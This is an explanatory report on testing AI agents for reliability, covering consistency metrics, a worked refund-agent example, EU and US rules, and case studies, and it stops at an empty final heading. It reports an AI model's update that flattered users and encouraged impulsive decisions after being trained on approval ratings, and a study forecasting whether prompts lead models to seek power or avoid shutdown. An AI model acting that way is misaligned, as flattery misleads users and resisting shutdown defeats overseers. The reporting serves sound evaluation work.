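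A long time horizon at 50% success does not mean that reliable use is close. If a model were equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, a 10-hour horizon at 50% success would mean a horizon of about three hours at 80% and only nine minutes at 99%. The 99% horizon would have to double about six times to reach 10 hours. METR (2026) warns that some tasks are worth automating only at 98% success or more, particularly when the results are hard to check. It does not report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

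People fail at long tasks too, so perfection may be the wrong target. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a forum post, uses METR's data to estimate the longest tasks on which models are at least as reliable as people. The length of those tasks doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the usual measure, which is based on a 50% success rate, over the same period. But METR says the people it tested often failed for reasons unrelated to the task, which would make them look less reliable than they are and models look better by comparison.

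The chance of failure probably changes during a task. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), agents got 58% of steps right in the first third of long tasks and 44% in the last third, and they rarely recovered from a mistake. Larger models did better at each step, but the gains shrank as models grew. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* concludes that every model will miss any fixed target if the task is long enough, but this follows only if errors go unrepaired.

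Older research on image recognition also gives mixed support to waiting for better models. A Stanford project funded by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, compared more than 500 models on animal photographs, medical images and satellite pictures. Most changes to training improved only one of five measures of reliability. The main exception was pretraining on a broad collection of data, which improved several at once. This shows that a general advance can improve reliability broadly, but today's foundation models already use pretraining, and the next advance may not have the same effect.

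### Is reliability just accuracy under another name?

Two models with the same accuracy, if it is below 100%, can differ in ways that matter to a user, as Model A and Model B did. Some people consider separate tests of reliability redundant because a model that was always right would also be perfectly consistent and could truthfully report 100% confidence. Rabanser and colleagues accept this point for perfect models but consider it irrelevant in practice, because agents are far from perfect and researchers keep writing harder tests.

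The objection gets stronger as accuracy rises. On the outcome consistency measure, an agent that is 80% accurate can score anywhere from 0.36 to 1, while one that is 99% accurate must score at least 0.96, so a separate consistency score adds little at that level. The pattern of the remaining failures still matters at high volume, though, because a company that handles 50,000 requests a month at 99% accuracy has 500 failures a month.

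Accuracy scores can also miss bad conduct. Rabanser and colleagues describe a hypothetical airline agent that changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check because the caller gave a booking reference. The caller is the real customer, so nobody is harmed, but someone who guessed a reference could get into a stranger's booking the same way. An agent with this fault could still score 100% on results, so even perfect accuracy would remove the need for testing only if it also covered how the agent behaves along the way.

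### When does testing pay for itself?

Testing for a fault pays when its cost, including the cost of delay, is less than

chance that the fault exists × chance that testing finds it × harm it would do before the company fixed it.

Suppose a software company builds an agent that deletes old records from customers' databases, and it will do 2,000 jobs a month. The company thinks there is a 30% chance that the agent has a fault that makes it delete live data in one job out of 250. Each such deletion would cost $200,000 in repairs and compensation. Running 1,000 trial jobs on copies of databases would cost $20,000, and the two-week delay would cost another $10,000.

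If the fault exists, the trials have a 98% chance of revealing it (1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.98). The expected saving is 0.3 × 0.98 × $200,000, or about $59,000, nearly twice the cost. This assumes the company would otherwise notice the first deletion at once and switch the agent off. If it took a month to notice, it could expect eight deletions and a loss of $1.6 million.

The answer depends heavily on the 30% estimate. If the company would notice the first deletion immediately, testing costs more than it saves once the chance of a fault falls below about 15%. Testing is also worthwhile only if the company can repair the fault or keep the agent away from the jobs that trigger it. If the agent could do its work without permission to delete live data, removing that permission would be cheaper than any test.

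Suppose a small advertising agency uses a chatbot to draft 200 slogans a month. One in 20 is useless, and each useless draft costs $2 of somebody's time to read and discard, so bad drafts cost the agency $240 a year. A $5,000 test would take more than 20 years to repay its cost, even if it led to a perfect chatbot, so trying the product for an afternoon would be enough.

### Could human review replace testing?

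Review works well when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. Programmers can read and run the code an assistant suggests, and Rabanser and colleagues say this is how coding assistants became popular despite their mistakes.

People are worse at catching errors in other kinds of work. Zhou and colleagues asked participants to judge whether models' answers were correct. They found a safe area, where models made few mistakes and people caught most of them, only for easy additions and a wider range of anagrams. Elsewhere, people often accepted wrong answers, even to questions they recognised as hard. Most participants were not experts, and an accountant would presumably do better with accounts. But many products are for non-experts, such as the airline passenger who asked about bereavement fares.

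Review also costs money as long as the product is in use. If an employee spent five minutes checking each job by the database agent, at $30 an hour, the company would pay $5,000 a month, and in six months it would have spent more than the test costs. If the agent had the fault and the employee missed one in five bad deletions, more than one a month would still get through. The company could have people check only the doubtful cases, but many agents' confidence ratings don't reliably show which cases are doubtful.

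### Could staged release and monitoring replace testing?

A company can also start with a small release and watch what happens. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) describes the usual stages. The agent starts in shadow mode, where it proposes actions and a person decides whether to take them. It then acts on its own but needs approval for anything important, and finally it works alone within fixed limits. Most organisations in regulated fields stop before the last stage and keep a person in charge of destructive actions.

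When errors are frequent and modest, fixing them after a limited release can be better than testing in advance. Suppose an agent will handle 50,000 refunds a month and overpay 1% of them by $150. The company first gives it a tenth of the requests, about 167 a day, and has staff check every refund afterwards. The staff have a 97% chance of seeing an overpayment within two days. Those two days would cost the company about $500 in overpayments and $500 in wages. The company would also learn from real requests, which are hard to imitate in a laboratory.

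This works only if somebody checks the actual refunds. *Agent Delivery Engineering Predictive Reliability Framework* (2026) describes a common pattern in industry where the figures a company monitors stay normal for a long time while the quality of an agent's work declines. A dashboard that counts completed refunds would show nothing wrong here, and customers who were refunded too much would have little reason to complain.

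Monitoring is much less useful when the first failure does most of the damage. It could alert the software company that a database was gone, but it could not restore the data. The Princeton submission calls for ways to undo an agent's actions, especially where no person checks them first. If the company could restore any database within minutes, the first failure would do little damage and a staged release would be sensible.

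Shadow mode avoids most of this problem because nothing happens without a person's decision. It is a form of testing before release that uses live requests instead of invented ones. But it may take a long time to encounter a rare condition that a tester could create on purpose.

### Could legal liability replace testing?

A company that has to pay for the harm its product causes has a reason to test the product, even if no one tells it how. In the Air Canada case, the airline argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity and that the customer should have checked the information elsewhere. The tribunal rejected both arguments and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot's answers. This was one decision by a provincial tribunal, and courts elsewhere may rule differently.

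Liability mainly changes who pays for a failure. If customers had to bear the $200,000 loss from a deleted database, the software company could save $30,000 by not testing, even though testing would save the company and its customers more in total. Making the company pay for the loss gives it the same financial reason to prevent the failure that its customers would have.

But liability works only if people discover the error and can prove it. The Air Canada passenger found out because the airline refused a refund that its chatbot had promised. If the chatbot had wrongly told him that no discount existed, he would probably have paid the full fare and never known. Compensation also arrives late, may not cover the loss, and cannot repair some kinds of harm. Liability is therefore more useful as an incentive for companies to test than as a substitute for testing.

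### When is heavy testing a mistake?

If an agent makes fewer errors than the overworked staff it would assist, delaying its release hurts users as well as the company, because every month of extra testing means a month of avoidable mistakes. The fair comparison is with how people do the work now, and a company that demands perfection may keep a worse system in place.

Testing also burdens small firms more than large ones, because writing 500 good test cases costs about the same whether a product handles 500 requests a month or 500,000. If the cases cost $20,000, the small firm would spend more than $3 per request in the first year, and the large firm about a third of a cent. Firms can spread the cost over more years by reusing the tests when the model changes, and those with similar products could share a set of tests. A rule that required the same tests from everyone could still drive small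 firms out of low-risk uses.

Passing a test can give false assurance. Rabanser and colleagues warn that developers could raise their scores without fixing the faults, and that companies could use good scores to justify releasing a product too early. An agent can also be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing something its user did not want. A fault that affects one request in 10,000 would probably go undetected in 500 random tests, since the chance of seeing it even once is about 5%. Rabanser and colleagues therefore treat good scores as necessary for release but not sufficient. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) similarly recommends that organisations keep measuring reliability rather than assume that a capable model will be reliable.

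A required score can also be unsuitable for some uses. A minimum consistency score could rule out the better brainstorming tool, for example, so Rabanser and colleagues advise users to drop any measure that conflicts with their purpose.

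## How is testing built into development, and who requires it?

A team builds testing into development by deciding what counts as a failure and setting limits on those failures before it builds the product, then rerunning the tests after every change. Few laws yet require this of an ordinary AI product. The European Union (EU) has adopted detailed testing duties, but they cover only uses it considers high-risk, and the first do not apply until December 2027.

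A made-up example makes the process easier to follow. An online shop gets 20,000 refund requests a month and wants an AI agent to handle them. The agent talks to the customer, looks up the order, and then pays the refund, refuses it or passes the case to a member of staff.

### Deciding what the agent is for

The shop first writes down the agent's job and the conditions it will work in. The agent will handle written requests in English about orders from the shop's website. Customers can return goods within 30 days of delivery, and staff must approve any refund above $200. Phone calls and goods bought elsewhere are outside the agent's job, so the tests will not cover them.

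The shop then lists the failures that matter and sets a limit for each level of harm.

| Failure | Limit in testing |
|---|---|
| Paying the wrong person, paying more than $200 without approval, or revealing another customer's details | None in any run |
| Paying the wrong amount, paying an invalid claim, or refusing a valid one | At least 95% of runs right, and at least 90% of requests right on all five runs |
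| Giving a confusing explanation, or passing an easy case to staff | At most 10% of runs |

Passing a case to staff counts as right if the order record is missing or contradicts itself.

Testing alone cannot make the worst failures rare enough. If the agent paid the wrong person once in 1,000 requests, the shop would have 20 such payments a month. Ruling out even that rate would take about 3,000 independent requests without a failure. So the shop builds the limits into its payment software, which pays only the card used for the order and rejects anything above $200 without a code from staff. The order system shows the agent only the logged-in customer's orders. Pan and colleagues recommend controls like these, which an agent cannot switch off. They suggest describing an agent's job as carefully as a junior employee's, while giving it no more access than an untrusted program would get.

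The middle row has two limits because customers can ask again. If everyone asks once, the share of correct runs predicts how many requests will go wrong. But if the agent refuses an invalid claim four times out of five, a customer who tries five times has a 67% chance of getting paid (1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67).

### Building the tests

The shop picks 600 requests at random from the past three months. It reserves 300 for the final decision and uses the other 300 during development. It also collects 100 difficult cases from old complaints and from requests near the policy's limits, such as returns on day 30 and day 31. It scores these separately because mixing them with ordinary requests would make the agent look worse than customers will find it.

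Pandey (2026), in *Your ML model passed every test*, recommends testing with a few hundred cases chosen by people who know where the system breaks, and says these catch failures that 10,000 random examples miss. Pandey draws on nearly two decades of industry experience but gives no data. Pandey also warns against test cases that resemble the training data. The shop could make this mistake without training anything if its developers copied ten of the test requests into the agent's instructions as examples.

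Two employees separately decide the right outcome for each request. They disagree on 18 of the first 300, mostly because the policy doesn't specify whether the 30 days begin when the courier leaves a parcel with a neighbour or when the customer collects it. A manager has to settle this before anyone can say whether the agent is right.

The shop sets all its limits before it sees any results, so that it isn't tempted to choose limits the agent already meets. The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine give the same advice to the Department of Energy, which is considering foundation models for work such as reactor modelling and controlling power grids. The Academies' *Foundation Model Challenges* (2025) bases approval on criteria declared in advance for a specific task and set of conditions.

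### Checking the grader

A program grades each run by comparing the shop's database with the right outcome. When the right outcome is a refusal, an agent that did nothing would pass this check, as in some τ²-bench tasks, so the agent must also give the customer the correct reason for the refusal.

An AI judge checks the conversations for false statements about the policy. To test the judge, employees plant errors in 50 correct conversations and mix them with 150 unaltered ones. The judge finds 46 of the 50 errors and wrongly flags 6 of the 150 unaltered conversations.

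Even at these rates, most of the conversations the judge flags will be false alarms. If 2% of 1,500 conversations contain a false statement, the judge will flag about 28 of those 30 and about 59 of the others. The shop can use the flags to choose which 87 conversations a person should read, but it shouldn't treat the number of flags as a count of failures.

### When the average passes and pass^5 fails

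The agent attempts each of the 300 development requests five times and is right on 1,440 of 1,500 runs, or 96%, above the 95% minimum. But it is right on all five runs for only 255 requests, or 85%, below the 90% minimum. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 81% to 89%, so an unlucky choice of requests probably doesn't explain the shortfall.

Breaking down the results by type of order shows where most of the failures are:

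| Type of order | Requests | Right per run | Right on all five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a discount code | 40 | 79% | 25% |
| All others | 260 | 98.6% | 94.2% |
| Total | 300 | 96% | 85% |

Pandey wants every release to depend on a breakdown like this, citing a model that is 94% accurate overall but only 61% accurate on the customers who bring in most of the revenue. In the shop's logs, the agent does its own arithmetic to work out how much of a discount belongs to the returned item. It gets three of these requests wrong every time and another 27 wrong some of the time. The shop gives the agent a tool that calculates the amount.

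The shop also rewrites every request twice, once with typos and once with the facts in a different order, and runs each version five times. Accuracy falls only to 95.1%.

Injected faults reveal a more expensive problem, which is that the agent sometimes pays a refund twice. In 100 runs, a test program makes the payment tool report a time-out after the money has gone out. In seven of those runs, the agent assumes that the payment failed and pays again. The shop could tell the agent to check first, but it chooses the more dependable repair of changing its payment software, which now gives each refund a number and ignores a second payment with the same number.

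Pan and colleagues call this accelerated testing, because it creates in an afternoon conditions that might take months to arise in normal use. Engineers can speed up failures by running more tasks, making the inputs harder, or making the surroundings worse, as the time-outs do. Pan and colleagues cite experiments with network faults in which reliability depended on the software around an agent as well as the model.

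### The decision to release

After these changes, the agent is right on all five runs for 282 of the development requests. It now passes 31 of the 45 requests it had trouble with, but it fails at least once on four requests that it used to pass every time. The shop runs the old and new versions 20 more times on each of those four. On three, both versions are almost always right, so the earlier failures were probably chance. On the fourth, the old version is right all 20 times and the new one only eight. The customer in that request had paid partly with a gift card, which the new calculation tool ignores. The shop decides to send all gift-card orders to staff until it repairs the tool.

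The final round uses the 300 locked requests, because the shop has adjusted the agent to suit the development ones.

| Measure | Limit | First round | Final round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right per run | At least 95% | 96.0% | 98.0% |
| Right on all five runs | At least 90% | 85.0% | 93.0% |
| Right per run, reworded requests | At least 93% | 95.1% | 97.3% |
| Double payments in 100 time-outs | 0 | 7 | 0 |
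| Severe failures | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent meets every limit, so the shop approves a limited release. If it had failed, the shop would have needed 300 new requests for the next attempt, because the locked set becomes another development set once developers study it and fix the agent's mistakes on it.

A product that fails a test can sometimes still be released with limits. The National Academies suggest restricting a model to the conditions where the evidence supports it, or letting it give advice that nobody acts on automatically. The shop could have released the first version only for orders without a discount code, 94% of which it got right on all five runs.

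### Releasing in stages and learning from failures

The shop starts by giving the agent 5% of requests, about 33 a day, and has staff check every one. If the agent is wrong on 2% of requests, as in the final round, it should make about ten mistakes in the first 500. The shop will switch it off if it makes 20. An agent with a 2% error rate has less than a 1% chance of triggering this rule, while one with a 5% error rate has about an 87% chance. A single severe failure will also stop the release.

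The shop has to be able to switch the model off quickly. Pandey has seen teams discover during an incident that their "instant rollback" took 40 minutes and three approvals, so before the release begins, the shop practises handing requests back to staff.

In the second week, a customer who has ordered the same lamp twice asks to return one, and the agent refunds the wrong order. The shop adds this conversation to its regression tests, along with several variants involving other products and dates, because a developer could make the original conversation pass without solving the general problem. Regression tests show whether old faults have come back, but they are a poor measure of overall accuracy because the shop chose cases the agent had failed.

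Repairs should lower the failure rate, and checking this requires a count of requests as well as failures. Pan and colleagues analyzed 479 occasions when a self-driving car left autonomous mode during tests by four companies on California's roads between December 2017 and November 2019. A simple analysis of events per mile suggests that Waymo's rate fell by about 2% a month. But the monthly numbers varied more than that analysis assumes, and after allowing for this, they could not distinguish the decline from no change. The improvements at Cruise and Pony AI were still distinguishable from no change after the same adjustment. Similarly, the shop may see one good month after a repair that fixed very little.

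### What the model's maker can test

The model's maker can run thousands of general tasks, compare a new version with the old one, and retrain the model if the results are poor. It could have discovered this way that the model is weak at arithmetic. But only the shop has its payment and calculation tools, its refund policy and a record of what its customers ask, so the maker could not have discovered that the payment tool reports a time-out after paying, or that the calculation tool ignores gift cards.

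The shop cannot look inside a model it rents over the internet. The National Academies note that secret model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and closed software often prevent rigorous checks when industry works with the Department of Energy. Outsiders can still measure how often the model fails, but they have a harder time finding out why.

The EU's AI Act also divides the work, but between a "provider" and a "deployer". The provider is whoever puts an AI system on the market or into service under its own name, often a company that built a product on someone else's model. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system. Under the European Commission's *Article 15*, the instructions for a high-risk system must state how accurate it is and how the provider measured this. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must follow those instructions, have competent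 people oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months. They must also tell the provider and the authorities about risks and incidents. An employer that buys software to sort job applications would be a deployer, and one that builds its own could be both provider and deployer.

### Why a change means testing again

Pan and colleagues recommend retesting the affected parts whenever a company changes the model, its instructions, its tools or the way it works. The National Academies go further and want a model to qualify again after any change to the data, the model, the control system it works with or the operating conditions.

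The best-known evidence comes from *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Accuracy at telling whether a number is prime fell from 84% to 51%, while performance on questions that required combining several facts improved. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version added formatting marks around the code. A person would have ignored the marks, but they would have broken a product that ran the code automatically.

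A more recent study, *AgentFixer* (Mulian, Galanti and colleagues, 2026), describes fifteen automatic checks for faults such as contradictory instructions, output in the wrong format, or an action that doesn't match the model's stated reasoning. The researchers, who work at IBM, used the checks on CUGA, the company's general-purpose agent. They then changed only CUGA's instructions and tested it on 204 tasks on a simulated website for managing software projects.

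| Model | Solved at least once in three runs | Average success per run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47% → 52% | 41% → 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 38% → 46% | 32% → 35% |
| Mistral Medium | 35% → 42% | 30% → 34% |

Solving a task at least once in three runs is a measure of capability, although Mulian and colleagues present these gains as gains in reliability. Llama gained eight percentage points on that measure but only three on average success, so it probably solved many of the additional tasks only some of the time. The paper does not report how many tasks each model solved on all three runs.

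The rewritten instructions also broke some tasks. GPT-4o gained ten tasks and lost one, Llama gained twelve and lost four, and Mistral gained eight and lost two. These counts imply net gains of about four percentage points for Llama and three for Mistral, roughly half of what the table shows, so the counts may describe an earlier revision. Chance could also explain part of the pattern, since a split at least as uneven as Llama's would occur about 8% of the time if the new instructions had made no difference overall.

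The checks were very sensitive, and many of the problems they flagged were harmless. A simpler method gave clearer explanations. When one model had solved a task that another had failed, the researchers gave an AI judge both records instead of only the failed one. This improved the explanation in 12 of 26 cases and made it no worse in the others. In one task about a Spotify subscription, the judge had first reported only that the agent gave no valid answer. With both records, it found that a rounding error had made the agent miscalculate the remaining days. The refund shop could have a judge compare a successful run and a failed run of the same request, since many of its problem requests succeed on some runs and fail on others.

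Retesting everything is often easier than working out which parts a change affects. If each conversation costs 20 cents, the shop can repeat all 1,500 runs for $300. Most of the expense went into deciding the right answers, which the shop can reuse until the policy changes.

A company may not know that a model has changed, so the shop also runs the same 50 requests every night. If the agent is still right 98% of the time, it will get four or more wrong about once every two months. If its accuracy falls to 90%, that will happen on about three nights out of four.

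### What WhatsApp learned from two years of use

WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service, has published one of the more detailed accounts of testing inside a large company. *WhatsCode* (Mao, Kapus and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that used AI to write and repair WhatsApp's software over 25 months. Engineers accepted more than 3,000 of its changes.

One part of the system repaired faults that automatic code checks had flagged. The model edited a short passage of code, and ordinary software checked the style, compiled the program and ran a limited set of tests. If a check failed, the model received the error and tried again, up to five times. A person reviewed any edit that passed. WhatsApp later set four levels of independence for the system according to risk, from acting alone on low-risk tasks to having people lead important changes.

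Acceptance rates ranged from 9% for one kind of repair to 100% for another, though the 100% rate covers only 15 changes. In the clearest case, the system wrote 632 changes to replace an unsafe piece of code. Engineers accepted 252 as written, accepted 312 after editing them, and abandoned 68. The success rate is 89% if edited changes count as successes and 40% if they count as failures. The paper's table gives 83% because it excludes the edited changes and 16 duplicates.

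Not every unaccepted change was bad. A dedicated team reviewed the replacements for the unsafe code, while changes of another kind went to engineers across the company, who often ignored them. Only 31% of this second kind were accepted without edits. Mao and colleagues attribute much of the difference in acceptance to who reviewed the changes. This is plausible, but the two kinds of change also differed in other ways.

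Acceptance doesn't prove a change was correct either. Mao and colleagues found that AI-written code could pass basic checks and still contain logic errors that appeared only under particular conditions. Some reviewers treated the changes as harmless routine edits and felt no responsibility for them. The paper reports that AI-written and human-written code had similar bug rates but gives no figures, and its authors work for Meta.

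The team's most useful lesson for other companies came from building a tool that ranks bug reports by urgency. The team was tempted to adjust the tool's instructions each time it handled a case badly, but fixing individual cases this way made the tool worse overall. The team now recommends measuring every change to the instructions against a full set of cases with known answers. The main text of its write-up gives the tool's precision as 90% for high-priority bugs, while the summary gives 86% for bug triage in general.

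### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act contains the closest legal equivalent to the shop's process. The European Commission's *Article 9* requires providers to test high-risk systems before release, using "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose, and to show that the systems perform consistently. Providers must also look for foreseeable risks, reduce them to an acceptable level and take account of what they learn after release. Under Article 15, high-risk systems should withstand errors and faults as far as possible, for example by having a backup.

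These duties mainly concern reliability. Article 15 also covers attacks, such as tampering with the training data, but a provider could breach either article even if nobody had attacked its system.

The refund agent would probably not be subject to the testing duties. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples of high-risk uses, including marking exams, sorting job applications, deciding who gets a loan and assisting in surgery, and a shop's refunds are not among them. A bank that used the same model to score loan applications would have to meet the duties, because they depend on how a model is used as well as on the model itself.

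The duties do not apply yet because the EU postponed them in a law that White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* dates to 27 July 2026. They are now due to apply to the main list of high-risk uses, which includes hiring and credit scoring, from 2 December 2027. AI built into products that already have their own safety laws will follow on 2 August 2028.

One reason for the delay is that the technical standards are late. A provider that follows an official EU standard can presume it complies with the corresponding part of the Act. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on how providers manage quality. Until the others appear, companies have to decide for themselves what an "appropriate" level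 of accuracy is. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal problems and shortcomings in the Act's provisions on both subjects.

Since August 2025, the Act has also applied separate rules to the makers of general-purpose models. Article 55 requires makers of the most powerful models to evaluate them and reduce "systemic" risks, such as help with building weapons or carrying out major cyberattacks. These requirements mostly address severe harm, so a model could meet them and still miscalculate refunds.

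### What US agencies ask for

The United States has no general law like the AI Act. Instead, NIST publishes voluntary guidance that covers ordinary reliability as well as serious risks. Organisations that follow its risk management framework assign responsibility for AI, describe how they will use it, measure the risks and act on the results. Pan and colleagues report that NIST has also drafted a more specific testing method, the TEVV-Athlon (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation). Under the 2026 draft, an organisation states its objectives, builds tests that suit the setting, takes the measurements and then questions the evidence. The refund shop's process fits this outline well, though the shop doesn't have to follow it.

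Medicine has stricter rules. In the US, the maker of a medical device generally has to get permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since 2022, the law has allowed the FDA to approve a maker's plan for future changes. The FDA's 2024 guidance on AI devices says that a plan should describe each change, explain how the maker will test it, and assess its risks. The maker can then update the device without a new application if it stays within the plan. This is a practical way to handle retesting, because the regulator and the maker agree on the test before the new version exists.

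### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up one of its terms as "police yourselves".

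The companies agreed to the first deadlines on 3 December. They are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) reports that the companies also set January dates for board reviews. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding", so the government may have little recourse if a company misses a date.

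The deadlines cover how the companies organise and check their safety work, and none sets a level of reliability for ordinary tasks. The control standards could still affect reliability. If they required companies to set limits before testing and record every failed test, auditors could check whether a company had followed its own rules. But if they covered only dangerous uses, such as cyberattacks, a customer such as the refund shop would learn very little from the accord about whether the next version of its model will calculate a discount correctly.

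## What does testing before release miss?

A test misses failures that are too rare to appear among its cases and failures that it doesn't reproduce or measure. Adding more cases helps catch rare failures, but not those the test doesn't measure.

### How much do 300 clean tests prove?

If a system fails on a share p of requests, the chance that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

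(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n.

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures a month at that rate, with 20,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 1,900 |
| 300 | 1% | 200 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 20 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 2 |

The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero. But an agent that fails once in 500 requests has a 55% chance of passing 300 trials in a row. If one trial does fail, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so a team would need about 470 trials instead of 300 to keep it below 1%.

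Popular products need much larger tests. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT in spring 2025. If each of them sent one request a week, a failure that occurs once in a million requests would affect about 500 people a week. Ruling out that failure rate would take about 3 million trials without a failure.

The rule also assumes that the trials are independent. The refund shop in the previous section saw no severe failures in the 1,500 runs of its final test, which would give a bound of 0.2%. But those runs came from only 300 requests, each run five times. If a request that causes a severe failure does so every time, the four extra runs add no information and the bound is 1%, or up to 200 failures a month instead of 40. Without any failures to examine, the shop can't tell how they cluster, or which figure is closer. It is safer to count requests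 instead of runs, and to count closely related requests as one.

### Can developers forecast failures they have not seen?

A model that handles a request correctly once might still fail on it one time in a hundred. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these small probabilities to predict failures across many more requests than they test. They estimate each request's chance of failure by running it many times or, for one exact output, by calculating the probability that the model would produce it.

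The researchers then look at how quickly this chance rises towards the worst requests. If p is the failure chance of the worst request among n, extreme value theory suggests that −log(−log p) should rise in a nearly straight line with log n. They fit a line to the ten worst requests in the test and extend it to larger n.

For example, suppose that among 1,000 test requests, the tenth worst fails 1% of the time (10⁻²) and the worst fails 10% of the time (10⁻¹). The tenth worst of 1,000 represents the worst in 100, so the exponent has halved from −2 to −1 with a tenfold increase in requests. If it keeps halving with each tenfold increase, the worst of 10,000 requests will fail about 32% of the time (10⁻⁰·⁵) and the worst of 100,000 about 56%. A team that ran each of its 1,000 requests only once would probably have seen no failures.

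Jones and colleagues used between 100 and 1,000 requests to forecast how likely the worst request among 10,000 to 90,000 was to produce an unwanted response. Most of these experiments concerned requests for dangerous chemical or biological instructions. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than ones that are too high because they make a model seem safer than it is.

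In an experiment closer to ordinary use, researchers wrote 100,000 sets of instructions for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, then used multiple-choice questions to see whether any set of instructions would lead a model to seek power or avoid being shut down. Forecasts of the worst case were off by 5 percentage points on average, but by 14 points when no test case had yet made the bad answer the more likely one, which is when a developer would most need a forecast.

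The method can take a lot of computing. To study freely written answers, the researchers sampled at least 100 outputs for each of 10,000 requests, or at least a million in all. The method also assumes that future requests will resemble the test requests, and the researchers checked it only on sets up to 1,000 times larger than the test. A forecast that is off by a factor of ten is too imprecise to support a promise to customers, but it could still warn a team that failures the test didn't show will soon appear.

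### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. The update had passed the checks described in OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests of maths, coding and chat. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. No release test measured sycophancy, the tendency to please people at the expense of honesty, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI had tests for hallucination and deception, but used them mainly to track progress rather than to block releases.

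Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the good test results, and it released the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was badly suited to finding this fault. The update added a training reward for answers that users gave a thumbs-up, and the A/B test results OpenAI looked at also included thumbs-up ratings. A model that had learned to win approval by agreeing with people would do well on both. Testing with more users would have measured their approval more precisely, but it would not have shown whether the answers they approved of were good for them.

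OpenAI also believes that several changes together caused the problem, though each had looked beneficial alone. Ten changes have 1,024 possible combinations, too many to test thoroughly. A team can instead test the version it plans to release, along with ten others that each leave out one change.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, to let behaviour problems block a release even when the numbers looked good, and to sometimes offer volunteers an early version. Giving more weight to testers' impressions makes sense after this case, but one correct warning does not show how often such warnings are right. A company could find out by recording testers' concerns before each release and checking afterwards which ones were correct.

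### Three faults in Anthropic's servers

In August and early September 2025, some of Claude's answers got worse because of three faults in the systems that run it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, traces each one:

- **Routing.** From 5 August, about 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model went to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to how the servers shared work made this more common, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of requests.
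- **Corrupted output.** A wrong setting occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, or obvious errors into code.
- **Lost tokens.** A fast, approximate method of finding the most probable next tokens sometimes dropped the best one. This happened only with certain batch sizes, and turning on debugging tools could change the result. A temporary repair from December 2024 had hidden the fault until Anthropic removed it, believing that it had fixed the underlying problem.

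Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety tests, had engineers try the system, and released changes to a small group first. It says these checks missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

Tests may also have missed the problem because it affected so few requests. If accuracy fell from 90% to 50% on the 0.8% of requests that went to the wrong servers, average accuracy would fall by only about 0.3 percentage points. A test with 1,000 questions has an error bar of almost two points, and narrowing that to 0.3 would take about 34,000 questions. Counting the requests that reached the wrong type of server would have revealed the problem with much less work.

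The problem also affected some people more than the average suggests. Follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first, so these people got one poor answer after another. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong servers.

Anthropic responded by developing tests that better distinguished working systems from broken ones. It also said it would run quality tests continuously on the servers that customers use. This is a good way to catch a routing fault, which a test on separate servers cannot find however many questions it contains.

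### Claude Code in spring 2026

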